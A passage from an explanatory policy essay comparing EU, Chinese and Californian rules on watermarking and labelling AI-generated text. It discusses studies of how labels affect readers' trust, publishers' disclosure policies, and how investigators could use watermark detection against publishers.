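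An earlier draft of California's SB 942, in the California Legislature's *Bill Text*, would have required companies to offer a tool for checking text as well as other content. Lawmakers dropped the requirement for text because they thought the technology wasn't ready. In June 2024 CCIA, a technology industry association, objected in its *Floor Alert CA SB 942 Oppose as amended* (2024) that "there isn't a program that can watermark text". This was wrong, because Google had started watermarking Gemini's text the month before.

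The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its bill analysis, *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), that embedding disclosures in text was "not yet feasible at scale". Google was already doing this in Gemini, but it didn't publish the details of its method until October, so legislators had little to go on. The committee also noticed that the phrase "other digital content" might extend the bill to text, and suggested clarifying it. The final act instead names images, video and audio.

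The committee was also worried mainly about other media. Most of its examples of harm were fake pornography, cloned voices and doctored political videos.

SB 1000 also removed the duty to offer users a visible label. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), the bill's author argued that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic and labelled content is suspect, whether or not either is true. California made this change about two months after the EU made visible labels compulsory for some AI text.

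| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden mark in AI text | Yes, with exemptions | Yes, as metadata | No |
| Visible label on AI text | On published text about matters of public interest, unless the editorial exception applies | Yes | No |
| Who adds the visible label | The organisation that publishes the text | The AI service and the person who posts the text | Nobody |

### What labels do to readers

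*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two online experiments with a total of 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. When a headline was labelled as AI-generated, participants rated it as less accurate and were less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or a machine had written it. Labelling a headline "false" had an effect about three times as large.

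The second experiment found that people were sceptical because they assumed that AI had written the whole article without human supervision. That assumption would often be reasonable for a compulsory EU label. But readers would be just as sceptical if a careful newspaper voluntarily labelled an article its editors had checked, so the newspaper has good reason to use the exception and leave the label off.

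A label that lowers trust in a text may not make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The arguments shifted people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average. More than 90% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far views shifted or how accurate people thought the argument was.

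With roughly 530 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Calling the model an "expert" may also have made the label more flattering than a plain "AI generated" icon. The two studies differ on perceived accuracy, perhaps because readers can weigh the reasons in a full argument but have little besides the label to help them judge a headline. If so, the EU's icon will have more influence on people who skim an article than on people who read it.

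These results count against using labels to blunt AI propaganda. They matter less if the purpose is to inform readers, since people can know that a machine wrote an argument and still find it convincing. The image experiments described earlier also suggest that when only some AI content is labeled, people may trust the rest more. Under the editorial exception, a lot of AI text in the EU will have no label, although in principle someone will have checked it.

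### Stigma, free speech and spam labels

The Commission's main justification is that people can make better-informed decisions and exercise more autonomy if they know when content comes from AI. Bologa questions whether AI use should carry a stigma when it can be anything from spellchecking to ghostwriting. She mentions the novelist Olga Tokarczuk, who faced a backlash after saying she had asked a chatbot how to develop an idea "beautifully". Tokarczuk later said she used AI only for research.

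Bologa shares OpenAI's concern about people who write in a second language. She cites a British Council estimate that about four people have learned English as an additional language for every native speaker. Under the EU's labelling rule, an analyst who does her own research and has AI polish the prose doesn't need to label her report if a competent person checks the final version and someone takes responsibility for it, but anyone with a detector can still find the watermark.

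Labeling rules also force publishers to say something they may not want to say, and American courts often treat this as a restriction on free speech. California's advertising industry raised a similar objection to a separate law on AI-generated performers, saying the law "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech" (MediaPost's *Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026)). The objection would be more serious for political writing, where a label could drive readers away for reasons unrelated to the author's argument.

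Under the EU's exception, a campaign group that doesn't want a label must publish contact details for whoever is responsible. This takes away some anonymity, but the Code lets the group name a function, such as "the editor", so its members can keep their own names private. The requirement seems a modest burden in most of Europe, though it may deter groups that expect harassment.

Edwards compares labelling requirements with the "hopeless history" of compulsory spam labels. She expects ordinary people to accept marks that software adds automatically, while unscrupulous people evade them and free-speech enthusiasts find services without them. The comparison fits visible labels better than watermarks, because a publisher can break a labelling rule just by leaving the label off, as a spammer can.

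However, most spammers were hard to find, while a newspaper or listed company is easy to find and can pay a fine. Honest advertisers also had no way to avoid the spam tag, whereas a publisher can avoid the AI label by checking the text. The rule could therefore do some good even if very few labels ever appear, because it gives publishers a reason to check what their chatbots write.

### Publishers' own rules

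Academic publishers often ask for more disclosure than the law does. Todd Carpenter, who runs an information standards organisation, writes in The Scholarly Kitchen that Elsevier, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis, Wiley and many others have policies on authors' use of AI, and that disclosing that use is now best practice. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, says authors should state which tool they used and how. It doesn't accept an AI tool as an author, because a tool can't take responsibility for the work.

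A paper that has been through genuine peer review would normally need no label under Article 50(4), but its author may still have to tell the journal that they used AI. A written declaration can be much more informative than an icon. For example, an editor would have different concerns about "I used a chatbot to correct my English" and "a chatbot wrote the literature review".

Carpenter uses his own article to show how hard it is to decide which AI tools to disclose. A complete statement would list Apple's speech recognition, two features of Microsoft Word, Claude for fact-checking and critique, and Google's Gemini for finding and checking references, though he says none of these wrote the text in the usual sense. He worries that readers will make snap judgements from a yes-or-no flag, much as they assume every article in a leading journal is sound.

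These policies depend largely on authors' honesty. It is not encouraging that more than a fifth of the ICML reviewers who answered the anonymous survey admitted breaking a ban they had accepted.

### Finding a publisher that leaves the label off

Publishers know whether they used AI, so watermarks matter only when an investigator suspects a breach of the disclosure rules. In that case, their usefulness depends on the publisher's defence.

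Suppose a news site admits using AI but says that its editors review everything. A watermark would only confirm what the site has already admitted. An investigator needs to check the claim about review, and simple arithmetic may be enough. If the site publishes 300 articles a day and has two editors who each work eight hours, they have 3.2 minutes per article. They could hardly check the facts in that time, and the investigator can ask them how they do it.

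If the site denies using AI at all, a watermark could help a regulator, journalist or fact-checker who has access to the detector. A positive result would contradict the denial and justify a request for the site's records.

Rewriting weakens watermark evidence less against a publisher than against a student, because an investigator can test hundreds of the publisher's texts. In Aremu and colleagues' tests, a detector still found a standard watermark in about 3% of misuse-prone answers after another model had reworded them, at a false positive rate of one in a thousand. If the same rates held for 400 reworded articles, the detector would flag about 12, compared with an average of 0.4 false alarms for 400 unmarked articles. Twelve flags would be very strong evidence that the site had published watermarked text, even though a single flag would prove little about the article concerned.

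The calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, which may not be true if the site's articles repeat stock phrases. The investigator could check by running the detector on articles the site published before chatbots were available. The method also fails if the site used a model without a watermark, or if staff rewrote everything thoroughly enough to remove the signal. The site's records or former employees could still reveal that it used AI.

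Even a clear result shows only that the site's publisher used AI. The publisher can then change their account and claim that an editor reviewed the articles, so the investigator again has to ask about staff and working hours.

Neither labels nor watermarks help much against an anonymous propaganda site. Its owners won't label their articles, they can use a model that doesn't watermark its output, and the authorities may never find anyone to fine. The platforms that spread the articles aren't deployers, so the Commission can only encourage them to preserve any existing marks and labels.
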